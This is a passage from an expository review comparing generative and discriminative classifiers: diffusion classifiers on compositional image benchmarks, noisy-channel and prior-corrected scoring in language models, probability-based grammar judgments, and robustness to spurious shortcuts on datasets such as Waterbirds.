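| Recognising objects (VisMin) | 91% | 79% | 80% | 46% |
| Counting (SPEC) | 47% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

The diffusion classifiers did best on position, where SD 3 Medium had the highest average of all the models. They were roughly level with CLIP on complex attributes, and worse than it at recognising objects and counting. VisMin uses pairs of pictures and captions, as Winoground does, so chance is 25% and the 9% score on VisMin is far below it. A model can score below chance in this way when it tends to choose the same caption for both pictures.

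SD 3 Medium is the best of the three at drawing complicated scenes, yet it averaged 39% on these tasks, compared with 43% for the older versions. Krojer and colleagues had similarly found that Stable Diffusion XL did worse than version 2.1 on nearly all of their tests. They suggested that either the newer model had weaknesses that other tests hadn't revealed, or their method measured something narrower than understanding, such as sensitivity to the text. They also noticed that XL often gave its top two candidates exactly the same score. Rounding may have contributed to these ties, since Jeong and colleagues had to compute the errors at higher numerical precision to avoid them.

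### Recognising its own pictures

To find out why the better generator was the worse classifier, Jeong and colleagues tested the models on pictures the models had drawn. Each version of Stable Diffusion drew four pictures for each of a set of captions, such as "a parking meter left of a teddy bear". Three people checked the pictures, and a picture counted as correct only if all three approved it. The classifier then had to choose the original caption from a list. For positions, the options were "left of", "right of", "above" and "below".

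The next table covers pictures by SD 3 Medium. The last three columns include only the correct pictures.

| Task | Drawn correctly | Recognised by SD 3 Medium | Recognised by SD 2.0 | Recognised by OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Two objects | 77% | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| Colour of one object | 84% | 98% | 87% | 96% |
| Colours of two objects | 63% | 95% | 63% | 49% |
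| Position | 28% | 89% | 34% | 33% |
| Counting | 72% | 91% | 61% | 97% |

SD 3 Medium recognised almost everything it could draw, including positions. The other two models were not much better than chance at recognising positions. Across models and tasks, drawing accuracy and recognition accuracy had a correlation of 0.77.

However, a model has an unfair advantage in classifying its own pictures. It generated each one to be probable under the original caption, and may have left traces of that caption that have nothing to do with where the objects are. Jeong and colleagues argue against this because the classifiers did better on correct pictures than on all pictures. But the advantage doesn't disappear on the incorrect ones. SD 3 Medium chose the original caption for 72% of all 400 position pictures and 89% of the 113 correct ones, so it also chose that caption for about 65% of the 287 pictures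 that the checkers rejected. The same calculation for OpenCLIP gives about 37%. Some rejected pictures were merely ambiguous, so the original caption may have been partly right. Even so, the 89% probably overstates how well SD 3 Medium recognises positions.

SD 3 Medium's accuracy fell by up to 40 percentage points on pictures drawn by the other versions of Stable Diffusion. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to a domain gap, a difference in style between the pictures a model draws and the ones it has to classify. SD 3 Medium tends to draw glossy, high-resolution pictures with the objects in the centre. When they shrank its own pictures but kept the objects the same, its accuracy fell from 96% to 58% on counting and from 94% to 71% on positions.

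The domain gap matters less if the classifier uses the right noise levels. On some tasks with pictures generated by SD 2.0, SD 3 Medium had zero accuracy at more than half of the individual noise levels. As in the earlier tests of single noise levels, the useful ones were intermediate. When Jeong and colleagues added noise to a picture and let the model redraw it with a right or wrong caption, the model edited the original to fit the caption only at intermediate levels.

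They therefore learned a new weight for each noise level, using 5% of a benchmark's labelled pictures for training and another 5% for validation. On the remaining pictures, SD 3 Medium's accuracy rose from 63% to 98% at matching colours to shapes, and from 30% to 42% on one test of positions. The older versions gained much less.

SD 3 Medium's accuracy on positions in pictures by the older versions rose from 33% to 95% when weights were fitted to the test pictures themselves, but this result is less convincing. The older versions had drawn only 25 correct position pictures between them, and there were up to 100 weights to fit, so a high score was almost guaranteed if the test used only correct pictures.

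### Large objects and large backgrounds

The background test by Fathi and colleagues is part of ASOB-Bench, a larger set of tests published in July 2026. ASOB-Bench also compares Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 on attribute binding and on scenes with one large object.

The attribute binding test used pictures of two objects, such as an orange carrot beside a purple eggplant. The model had to complete a caption like "a ___ carrot and another object". If it filled the blank with "purple", it had bound the eggplant's colour to the carrot. The table shows how often each model gave the right attribute and how often it gave the other object's.

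| Attribute | Right, diffusion | Right, OpenCLIP | Other object's, diffusion | Other object's, OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural colours | 21.2% | 11.2% | 64.0% | 86.7% |
| Unnatural colours | 61.5% | 61.9% | 33.9% | 36.1% |
| Parts | 11.2% | 9.5% | 16.0% | 60.2% |
| Material | 7.9% | 25.9% | 15.6% | 44.5% |
| Shape | 55.4% | 38.2% | 44.6% | 61.9% |
| Size | 53.3% | 33.8% | 46.7% | 66.2% |
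| Temperature | 48.7% | 25.8% | 51.3% | 74.2% |

The diffusion classifier gave the other object's attribute less often than OpenCLIP in every category. Fathi and colleagues write that it was also right more often in every category, but in their table OpenCLIP was far more accurate on material and very slightly more accurate on unnatural colours.

Their summary measure of bias is

(share misbound − share right + 1) / 2

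which is 1 if the model always misbinds and 0 if it is always right. A model that never gives either answer scores 0.5, so a poor classifier can appear less biased simply by making other mistakes. On material, the diffusion classifier scored 0.54 and OpenCLIP 0.59, although the diffusion classifier was right only 7.9% of the time. For shape, size and temperature, the model was effectively choosing between two answers, and the diffusion classifier's accuracy was close to 50%. It avoided OpenCLIP's strong tendency to misbind, but was not much better than a coin toss.

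With natural colours, both models usually got the carrot wrong. Fathi and colleagues suggest that the word "carrot" already implies orange, so the models attach the colour in the caption to the other object. Both models did much better when the objects had unnatural colours, which fits this explanation.

The next test used scenes of two to five objects, one of them much larger than the rest. Each model had to choose between a correct caption and one that changed a single object. In the easy version, the wrong caption changed the largest object, which the correct caption named first. In the hard version, it changed a smaller object, and the correct caption named the largest object last. The diffusion classifier's accuracy fell from 95.3% in the easy version to 58.5% in the hard one, while OpenCLIP's fell from 99.7% to 76.8%. In a separate analysis, the diffusion classifier's errors depended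 on the size of the objects, and word order had almost no effect.

Size matters because the denoising error is a sum over the whole picture. Suppose a picture contains a large fork that covers 6,000 pixels and a small mug that covers 400, and the wrong caption replaces "mug" with "apple". These numbers are invented:

| Region | Pixels | Extra error per pixel with the wrong caption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
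| Mug | 400 | +0.010 | +4 |
| Fork | 6,000 | −0.001 | −6 |
| Whole picture | | | −2 |

The caption with "apple" correctly gets a higher error on the mug, but its total error is still lower, so the classifier chooses the wrong caption. Ideally, the fork would not affect the comparison, since both captions mention it and the classifier uses the same noise for each. In practice, changing one word slightly alters the network's predictions everywhere, and a small change over a large area can outweigh a large change over a small one. Stable Diffusion adds up errors over the values of a compressed image, but the effect is the same. A more exact likelihood would not necessarily help, because the log-likelihood also covers the whole picture. To fix the problem, the network's predictions for the fork would have to stop depending on the word "mug".

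The same mechanism explains the results of the background test, which the next table gives in full.

| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Redrawn to suit the object's name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Clashing colours | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Clashing texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

The diffusion classifier lost 19 points with a clashing texture, and OpenCLIP lost 7. (The paper's text puts OpenCLIP's losses at about 2 points, but its table gives 5.5 and 7.4.) The diffusion classifier also lost 10 points when the background was removed, and gained almost 6 when the new background suited the object, so it was evidently using the background as evidence for the label. This is reasonable for a model of whole pictures, since ducks usually appear near water, but it makes the label a poor guide to whether the model has recognised the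 duck.

Stable Diffusion 3 showed the same three biases in a smaller test, although its accuracy was much lower. It correctly classified 42.1% of the pictures with original backgrounds and 26.7% of those with clashing textures.

### The generative AI paradox

People can usually judge things that they could never make. Most of us can tell whether a portrait looks like its subject, but few of us can paint one. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that generative models are different, and may produce expert work without being able to understand it. For a task t, with g for performance at generating and u for performance at understanding, their hypothesis is

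if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

where ε is some reasonably large gap. In other words, a person who could generate as well as the model would understand the task much better than the model does.

The study measured understanding by asking models to pick the right answer from a list, or to answer questions about generated content. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than people at generating answers but worse at picking the right one. On one summarisation task, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

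The evidence on images is weaker because one model generated the images and another was tested on recognising them. Midjourney drew the pictures, and CLIP or OpenCLIP had to match them to captions. If OpenCLIP fails to recognise a scene that Midjourney drew, that doesn't show whether Midjourney would have recognised it. A diffusion classifier avoids this problem by using one network for both tasks.

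The results for diffusion classifiers are mixed. SD 3 Medium drew positions correctly in only 28% of its attempts, but it recognised 89% of the positions it had drawn correctly. We would not expect this from a model that draws well without understanding. On pictures from other sources, it classified worse than its predecessors even though it draws better, which is closer to the paradox. Neither result tests the hypothesis as West and colleagues stated it, because that would require a comparison with people who draw as well as the model does.

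Some evidence also suggests that the two abilities are connected. Krojer and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on captioned photographs, with mismatched captions such as "Goats keep watch on a herd of men" as examples to avoid. This raised its Winoground text score from 37.5% to 39.5%. On 105 difficult captions, people judged the fine-tuned model's drawings to be closer to the caption almost twice as often as the original model's. Some of the benefit probably came from the better captions alone, since fine-tuning without the mismatched ones also helped.

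### A missing concept or a poor score?

When a diffusion classifier gives a wrong answer, the network may lack the concept, or it may have the concept but the denoising error doesn't reflect it. We can test for the second case by changing how the score is calculated without changing the network. If the classifier then gives the right answer, the network must already have contained the information needed to produce it.

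By this test, many of the failures come from the scoring method. Subtracting the error measured without a caption raised Stable Diffusion from chance to 61.5% at finding photographs. Reweighting the noise levels raised SD 3 Medium from 63% to 98% at matching colours to shapes. The new weights came from labelled pictures, but they followed a curve with only four parameters, so fitting them is very unlikely to have taught the model to match colours to shapes.

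In another example, Jeong and colleagues used the captions with rearranged words to compare the denoising error with a score based on attention, the part of the network that links words to regions of the picture. On one set of photographs, SD 1.5 chose the real caption 23% of the time with the denoising error and 72% with the attention score. The attention score may have detected ungrammatical captions rather than matched captions to the picture, and it did worse than the denoising error on Winoground (20% against 32%). But the network clearly contained some information about word order that its denoising error did not reveal.

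Other failures seem to come from the network. Fathi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion to redraw a picture of a table and a round clock as "a square table and another object". It made the clock squarer and left the table almost unchanged. The model makes the same binding mistake when it draws as when it classifies, so a better score might not help.

*ORCA* (2026) proposes an explanation for such mistakes that falls between the two. It argues that the text encoder preserves which word goes with which, but in a form shaped by language, and that training the model to remove noise does not directly teach it to connect this information to images. Training a generator to match the features of a separate vision model improved its images, most of all in attribute binding, spatial relations and scenes with several objects.

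Counting is harder to diagnose. SD 3 Medium chose the right number for 91% of its own correct pictures but only 18% of SPEC's. Reweighting the noise levels added 5 points. The model might be unable to count in unfamiliar pictures, or the denoising error might be a bad way to measure counting at any noise level. Jeong and colleagues had the model generate pictures from SPEC's captions to measure the domain gap, but they do not report whether those pictures contained the right number of objects.

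## What do a language model's probabilities show that its answers do not?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and so to every possible text, but most users see only the answers it writes. To find out whether a model has learned that "Every child has studied" is better English than "Every child have studied", we can ask it or compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences, and these methods don't always agree. Similarly, a model can classify text by predicting the label from the text or the text from the label.

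### Three ways to label a text

Suppose we want to classify the film review "A three-hour cinema master class" as positive or negative. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can do this in three ways. In the table, x is the text, y is the label and K is the number of labels.

| Classifier | What the network reads | Probability it uses | Runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
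| Generative | The label, then the text | p(x\|y), the product of p(each word \| y, earlier words) | K |
| Pseudo-generative | The text, then the label | p(y\|x), from a network that also learned to predict the text | 1 |
| Discriminative | The text | p(y\|x), from a network that learned only to predict labels | 1 |

The discriminative version is usually an encoder, a transformer that processes each word using the words both before and after it. With 14 possible topics, a generative classifier needs 14 runs and a discriminative one needs one. Running the 14 in parallel saves time but not computation.

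The generative and pseudo-generative classifiers factor the same joint probability p(x, y) in different orders, so with perfect models they would always choose the same label. A real network has to learn each order from examples, so the two classifiers can disagree.

### Does modelling the text save labelled examples?

Ng and Jordan's comparison of naive Bayes with logistic regression gives some reason to think so. Naive Bayes only has to count, separately for each word, how often it appears in positive and in negative reviews. Logistic regression has to fit the weights of all the words together, because the best weight for "superb" depends on the weights of the words that tend to appear with it. With n features, naive Bayes needs a number of examples that grows with log n to get close to its limiting error. For logistic regression, the number grows in proportion to n. Going from 1,000 words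 to 1,000,000 therefore doubles the requirement for naive Bayes and multiplies it by 1,000 for logistic regression.

Because naive Bayes treats words as independent, it counts "San" and "Francisco" as two separate pieces of evidence although they nearly always appear together. With unlimited training data, its error may therefore be higher than logistic regression's. Naive Bayes is often more accurate with few examples, and logistic regression with many. *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"* (Xue and Titterington, 2008) challenged this pattern with further experiments and simulations.

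A transformer does not make this independence assumption, so the result may not apply to it. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, tested this on nine datasets, including film reviews, news articles and tweets. They trained networks of 1, 6 and 12 layers from scratch, on 128 to 4,096 examples or on the full training set. Besides the three classifiers in the table, they tested a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words, and a text diffusion model, which learns to restore gradually masked text. Both of these models classify by filling in a hidden label after the text, without scoring the text under each label. They are therefore closer to pseudo-generative classifiers, although Kasa and colleagues call the diffusion model generative.

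With 12 layers, the generative classifier and the diffusion model beat the discriminative classifier when examples were scarce, and their lead shrank as the training set grew. With 6 layers, the diffusion model did best on small training sets, but the discriminative classifier overtook it on large ones. Both results fit the two regimes. With a single layer, however, every classifier performed close to chance on small training sets, and only the discriminative one improved much with more data. Apparently, a network has to be large enough to model text before modeling it helps with classification.

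With 12 layers and the full training data, the masked language model outperformed every other approach, including the discriminative classifier. But it made 200 passes through the data and the discriminative classifier made only 30, which may explain part of its lead.

The cleanest comparison is between the generative and pseudo-generative classifiers, because they used the same GPT-2 architecture and differed mainly in whether the label came before or after the text. Putting the label first gave better and more consistent results with few examples, but putting it last usually worked better with many. This suggests that the direction of prediction itself matters.

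Calibration followed a different pattern. On film reviews with five grades, the discriminative classifier's probabilities were well calibrated with every amount of training data, while the masked language model needed a lot of data to match it. With few examples and 12 layers, the generative classifier was better calibrated than the pseudo-generative one on seven of the nine datasets. Larger networks were no better calibrated than smaller ones, and sometimes worse.

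Kasa and colleagues also damaged the test texts by deleting words at random or replacing them with random ones. For each 12-layer classifier trained on the full data, the next table shows how much damage it took to lower the score by 10%. A higher figure means a more robust classifier.

| Classifier | Words deleted | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 51.1% | 32.2% |
| Pseudo-generative | 46.7% | 22.2% |
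| Generative | 37.8% | 28.9% |
| Masked language model | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| Diffusion | 54.4% | 35.6% |

The generative classifier tolerated less damage than the discriminative one in both tests. Li and colleagues found that generative text classifiers had an advantage with shortcuts, but random damage is a different problem. The diffusion model was the most robust, probably because it learned from partly masked text, much as diffusion classifiers for images learn from noisy pictures.

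*Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers* (Rahaman, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found a related weakness in an older type of network. When the networks' numbers were stored with as few as three bits each to save memory, generative classifiers lost more accuracy than discriminative ones and were less robust to noisy text.

### Predicting the text from the label

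A pretrained language model can classify text with few labelled examples or none. To classify a review, the usual method is to give the model the review and compare the probabilities of "It was great" and "It was terrible" as continuations. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, reversed the order. They put each phrase first and measured how probable the review was after it. The term "noisy channel" comes from communication theory, where a receiver gets a garbled signal and works out which message most probably produced it.

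They compared this channel method with the usual direct method, using GPT-2 Large on eleven datasets. They also tried a corrected direct method, which divides each label's probability by its probability after an empty input. This stops a label from being chosen just because it is a common phrase. The worst-case figures in the next table are for the least successful label wording or choice of examples, averaged over the datasets.

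| Method | No examples: average | Worst case | 16 examples in the prompt: average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 43.5% | 34.9% | 38.5% | 29.1% |
| Direct, corrected | 50.5% | 43.6% | 48.8% | 36.9% |
| Channel | 52.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 50.8% |

The channel method's main advantage was stability. With the best wording and examples, the corrected direct method was the most accurate on most datasets, but it is hard to know in advance which wording and examples will work.

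By Bayes' rule, dividing p(y|x) by p(y) ranks the labels in the same order as p(x|y), so the corrected direct method and the channel method should give the same answer. Yet on a task of sorting questions by topic, with no examples, the corrected direct method scored 35.3% and the channel method scored 48.7%. An empty input gives only a rough estimate of p(y), which may account for some of the gap. But GPT-2's probabilities for a label given a text also aren't guaranteed to be consistent with its probabilities for the text given the label, so the two methods can favor different labels for the same text.

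The two methods also learn differently. In one experiment, Min and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained only a short sequence of numbers placed before the input. When all 16 training examples came from one class, the direct method scored 50.2% at sorting film reviews into two classes, since it had learned to give the same label every time. The channel method scored 85.5%, close to the 85.8% it reached with ordinary training examples. The direct method learns which labels to output, so it learns never to output a label missing from the training examples, whereas in the channel method the model only receives the label as input.

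With the full training data, direct methods overtook the channel method on the four datasets where Min and colleagues compared them. This result again fits the two regimes, even though GPT-2 had already learned from a huge amount of unlabelled text.

### When synonyms share the probability

Probabilities can also mislead in multiple-choice questions. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options include "whirlpool bath", "puddle" and "coffee cup". A language model might give most of the probability to "bathtub", a similar answer that isn't on the list. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so little is left for "whirlpool bath".

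Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each answer's probability by its prior probability, which they measure after a short neutral prompt such as "the answer is:". The numbers in this example are invented:

| Answer | On the list? | Probability after the question | Prior probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathtub | No | 0.300 | 0.0030 | 100 |
| Puddle | Yes | 0.012 | 0.0006 | 20 |
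| Whirlpool bath | Yes | 0.008 | 0.0001 | 80 |
| Coffee cup | Yes | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.5 |

Of the listed answers, "puddle" has the highest probability, but the question makes "whirlpool bath" 80 times as probable as usual and "puddle" only 20 times, so the corrected score picks "whirlpool bath". By Bayes' rule, this is the same as choosing the answer that makes the question most probable, as the channel method does. "Bathtub" and "whirlpool bath" can then both score well.

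The correction gave the best or joint best result on 10 of 16 tests with the largest GPT-3 model. The next table shows five of them. The middle column averages the log-probability over the words of each answer, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.

| Test | Raw probability | Average per word | Corrected by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
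| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (endings of passages) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

Dividing by the prior hurts accuracy when the prior is useful evidence. Many correct answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases from science lessons, which are probable even without the question. Many of the wrong endings in HellaSwag, which are computer-generated, are strange even without the context.

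It is less clear that competition between synonyms explains the gains. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by reversing the COPA questions, so that the model scored the same sentence after each option and different wordings no longer competed. In one example, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30 AM" had log-probabilities of −16 and −20 as reasons for a bar closing, but the closing itself had a log-probability of −12 after either. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition was the main reason raw probability performed poorly. But across their eight models, reversing the questions raised accuracy in four, made no difference in one and lowered it in three, including the largest, which fell from 85.2% to 83.6%.

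Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can matter at all. Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. Only 0.10 is left for every other answer. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total would be 0.45, which is still below 0.55. In general, competition cannot change the choice when

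1 − (total probability of the listed answers) < (probability of the top answer) − (probability of the runner-up)

Listing the options in the prompt makes this condition easier to meet. When models fine-tuned to follow instructions were given the options and two worked examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of their choices on each of three tests. But putting more probability on the listed answers did not always improve accuracy, and showing the options lowered the accuracy of some models trained only to predict text.

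The results suggest that post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, changes which score is the better guide. Correcting for the prior helped when the prompt did not list the options. It generally lowered accuracy for models that benefited from having the options listed, which tended to be the post-trained ones.

### Asking a model about a sentence

In these tests, the answer is the option the model scores highest. A different problem arises when researchers ask a model about language itself. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared such answers with the probabilities the same models assigned to sentences. They tested three Flan-T5 models and three models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families on predicting the next word, judging which of two words was more plausible, and judging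 grammar.

Hu and Levy tested grammar directly by checking whether the model gave "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". They also asked the model whether each sentence, shown alone, was good English, or showed it both and asked which was better. They worded each question three ways.

Measuring probabilities directly was nearly always the most accurate method across all the tasks. Judging one sentence at a time is harder than comparing two, so asking the models to do that was not quite a fair test of their answers. The answers improved when the models saw both sentences, but they were still generally less accurate than the probabilities. The further a question was from simple next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities.

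A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a grammatical rule, because a correct answer also requires the ability to interpret the question and the phrase "good English". Hu and Levy compare the difference between a model's probabilities and its answers to linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion.

Five of the six models had been fine-tuned on instructions, so the advantage of probabilities was not limited to models trained only to predict text. But Hu and Levy did not test the same models before that fine-tuning, and all six date from 2022 or earlier. Newer assistants are much better at answering questions, so this advantage may have shrunk. It can also be impossible to measure without access to a model's probabilities, and OpenAI stopped giving users the probabilities of arbitrary words from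 one of its GPT-3.5 models.

### How much does probability reveal about grammar?

A sentence can be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because people rarely have reason to say it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, separate the two. If m is the message a speaker wants to express and ε is the chance of a grammatical mistake, then approximately

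log p(correct sentence) = log p(m)

log p(sentence with one mistake) = log p(m) + log ε + constant

When two sentences express the same message, the message's log-probability, log p(m), cancels, and the difference between the sentences' log-probabilities reflects the mistake. When they express different messages, the message can matter more than the grammar. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", because people usually talk about one moon. With invented numbers, if a common message has a log-probability of −30, a rare one has −50, and a mistake lowers the log-probability by 8, then the common message with a mistake (−38) is still much more probable than the rare one without (−50).

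Hu and colleagues tested this account on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. As they predicted, the two sentences in a pair tended to have similar log-probabilities, and the gap between the log-probabilities tended to be larger when people judged the sentences to differ more in acceptability.

They then mixed all the English sentences together and tried to separate the grammatical ones by probability alone. The AUROC, here the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores above a random ungrammatical one, never exceeded 0.75, even after adjustments for length and word frequency. Within matched pairs, the models preferred the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time, only about five percentage points above the best adjusted score.

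Even good models, which almost never write ungrammatical text, showed this overlap. This can happen because there are a huge number of grammatical sentences, and most of them are very improbable. A model can give ungrammatical text a tiny share of the total probability and still give a particular ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than a rare grammatical one.

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) looked for grammatical knowledge in the internal activity of 25 models. They averaged the activity for grammatical sentences and for ungrammatical ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. To judge a new sentence, they measured how far the activity it produced pointed in that direction. This test, called a probe, detected grammar on 13% of 67 English datasets in the smallest model and on 94% in the largest Qwen3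 model.

When sentences were compared in pairs, the probe was up to 13.4 points less accurate than sentence probability in some models and up to 6.9 points more accurate in others. It did better, relative to sentence probability, in larger models. To check that it was not just detecting probability, the probe was built from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points, so the models' internal activity distinguishes grammar from probability better than their sentence probabilities do. This doesn't prove that the models use that information when they write. The probe beat sentence probability in nearly every model for some grammatical rules, but sentence probability was the better guide for others.

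## Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

Waterbirds is a collection of bird pictures whose artificial backgrounds were chosen to give classifiers a shortcut for telling waterbirds from landbirds. In 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird, with waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of the training images correctly.

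Li and colleagues (2025) argue that discriminative training encourages this. A network that learns p(y|x) adjusts itself after each image in proportion to its remaining error, 1 − p(y|x). With two labels, this error starts at about 0.5. Once the background alone gives the right label a probability of 0.999, the error is only 0.001, and the matching images barely change the network. Only the 240 mismatched images still produce large errors, and a big network can memorise those without learning what a waterbird looks like.

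A model of p(x|y) has to predict the whole picture. Predicting the water correctly doesn't reduce its error on the beak and feathers, so it must also learn about the bird. But the model can learn a core feature without relying on it to classify, because Bayes' rule counts everything in the picture as evidence, including the background. Li and colleagues expect the classifier to give most weight to the features that agree with the label most consistently, which should normally be the core features.

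### Results on five benchmarks

The five test datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA, Camelyon17, FMoW, and CivilComments. Camelyon17 contains tissue images, and FMoW contains satellite images from different regions and years. CivilComments contains online comments, some of them toxic, and its spurious features are mentions of groups such as Muslims or women.

The generative classifiers were diffusion models for images and an autoregressive model for comments. The discriminative classifiers were ResNets and a text encoder, trained either normally or with one of three methods meant to counter shortcuts. No method had access to labels for the spurious features. In the table, accuracy under shift means worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon17, where it means accuracy at the new hospital.

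| Dataset | In-distribution, standard | In-distribution, generative | Under shift, standard | Under shift, best discriminative | Under shift, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

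The generative classifier did best under distribution shift on all five datasets, but its lead over the best discriminative method ranged from 0.5 to 46.5 points. The smallest lead was on CelebA, whose test set contains only 180 blond men, according to *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026). If blond men are the worst-performing group, that lead amounts to classifying about one more of them correctly.

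On CelebA and CivilComments, the best discriminative method trained on equal numbers of examples from each class. The rare class makes up about 15% of CelebA (blond people) and about 11% of CivilComments (toxic comments). A classifier that chooses the rare label more readily will get more of the rare class right, which probably includes the worst group, but will make more mistakes overall. This may explain much of the generative classifier's result on CivilComments, where it made more than twice as many in-distribution errors as a classifier trained the standard way. It picked the label under which the comment was most probable, without using the prior, and so treated toxic comments as if they were as common as harmless ones.

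Li and colleagues also tested for effective robustness by plotting accuracy under shift against in-distribution accuracy for all their models. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers followed the same trend as the discriminative ones. Their better worst-group accuracy there accompanied better in-distribution accuracy, so it isn't evidence of special resistance to shortcuts. They were above the trend on CelebA and CivilComments, and perhaps on Camelyon17, where the results were noisy. On CelebA, though, class balancing gave almost the same worst-group accuracy as the generative classifier and a higher in-distribution accuracy (94.1%).

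The results on two other datasets, Living-17 and Entity-30, are harder to explain this way because the classes in each are about equally common. Both datasets test whether a classifier can recognise new subtypes of its classes. The generative classifiers were above the trend on both, with a much larger advantage on Entity-30.

### Size and pretraining

The diffusion model had 395 million parameters, while the smallest ResNet had 26 million. Li and colleagues tried larger ResNets, which helped slightly on FMoW and not at all on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and concluded that size did not explain the diffusion model's advantage. But their largest, ResNet-152, is only about a sixth of the diffusion model's size. The text experiments are stronger evidence against size as the explanation, because the generative model was smaller, with 42 million parameters against 67 million. Making a generative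 model larger doesn't always help either, since on Camelyon17 a small diffusion model did much better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times its size.

All the models in the main comparison started from scratch, which is unusual for image classifiers. Most people would start from a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tune it. Luo and colleagues report worst-group accuracies for a ResNet-50 of this kind:

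| Classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, from scratch | 32.2% | 50.5% |
| Generative, from scratch | 79.4% | 69.4% |
| Discriminative, pretrained | 73.2% | 44.6% |
| Discriminative, pretrained, with added synthetic images | 89.5% | 85.7% |

Pretraining removes most of the generative classifier's lead on Waterbirds but none of it on CelebA. One likely reason is that ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, so pretraining teaches the core feature for Waterbirds, but ImageNet has no labels for hair colour. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA, it improved but stayed well behind the generative classifier.

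The last row of the table uses a generative model to make training images. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the training set, then used it to generate more images of the rarer kinds, such as waterbirds on land. They found these kinds by grouping similar images automatically, so they needed no labels for the spurious feature. A discriminative network trained on the real and synthetic images, with its final layer retrained on a balanced synthetic set, beat the generative classifier by 10 points on Waterbirds and 16 on CelebA. The comparison favours the discriminative network, which was pretrained, but it shows that a generative model can help a classifier avoid shortcuts even when its likelihoods are not used to choose the label.

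The diffusion models relied partly on pretraining, because they worked on images compressed by a network trained on other pictures. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple linear compression fitted to each dataset, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. They concluded that the pretrained network gave no consistent advantage, because the replacement did better on CelebA and Camelyon17. On Waterbirds, however, the pretrained network accounts for more than a third of the diffusion model's lead over standard training.

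### Is the extra learning signal responsible?

To test their explanation, Li and colleagues measured how strongly individual comments from CivilComments influenced the networks' updates during training. The minority group was toxic comments about Black people. In the discriminative network, the influence of majority comments quickly fell almost to zero, while the influence of minority comments started high and then declined. In the generative network, both groups had about equal influence throughout, and that influence grew slightly over time.

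These measurements fit the argument, but they are weak evidence for it. A generative model can always make any one text a little more probable, so its gradient for that text never vanishes, whatever the model has learned. The size of the gradient also does not show what the model is learning. Most of the gradient may come from spelling and word order, which have little to do with whether a comment is toxic.

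A better test used the same autoregressive network with three training objectives. In the second row, the label comes after the text, as in the pseudo-generative classifiers described earlier.

| What the network learns | In-distribution | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| p(y\|x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| p(x\|y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The models have the same architecture and size, so neither can explain the 26-point gain in the last row. The model in the second row also has to model the whole text, so its learning signal shouldn't fade, yet it did no better than the first. Modelling the whole input therefore isn't enough to produce the gain. If the gain is real, it must come from modelling the input given the label.

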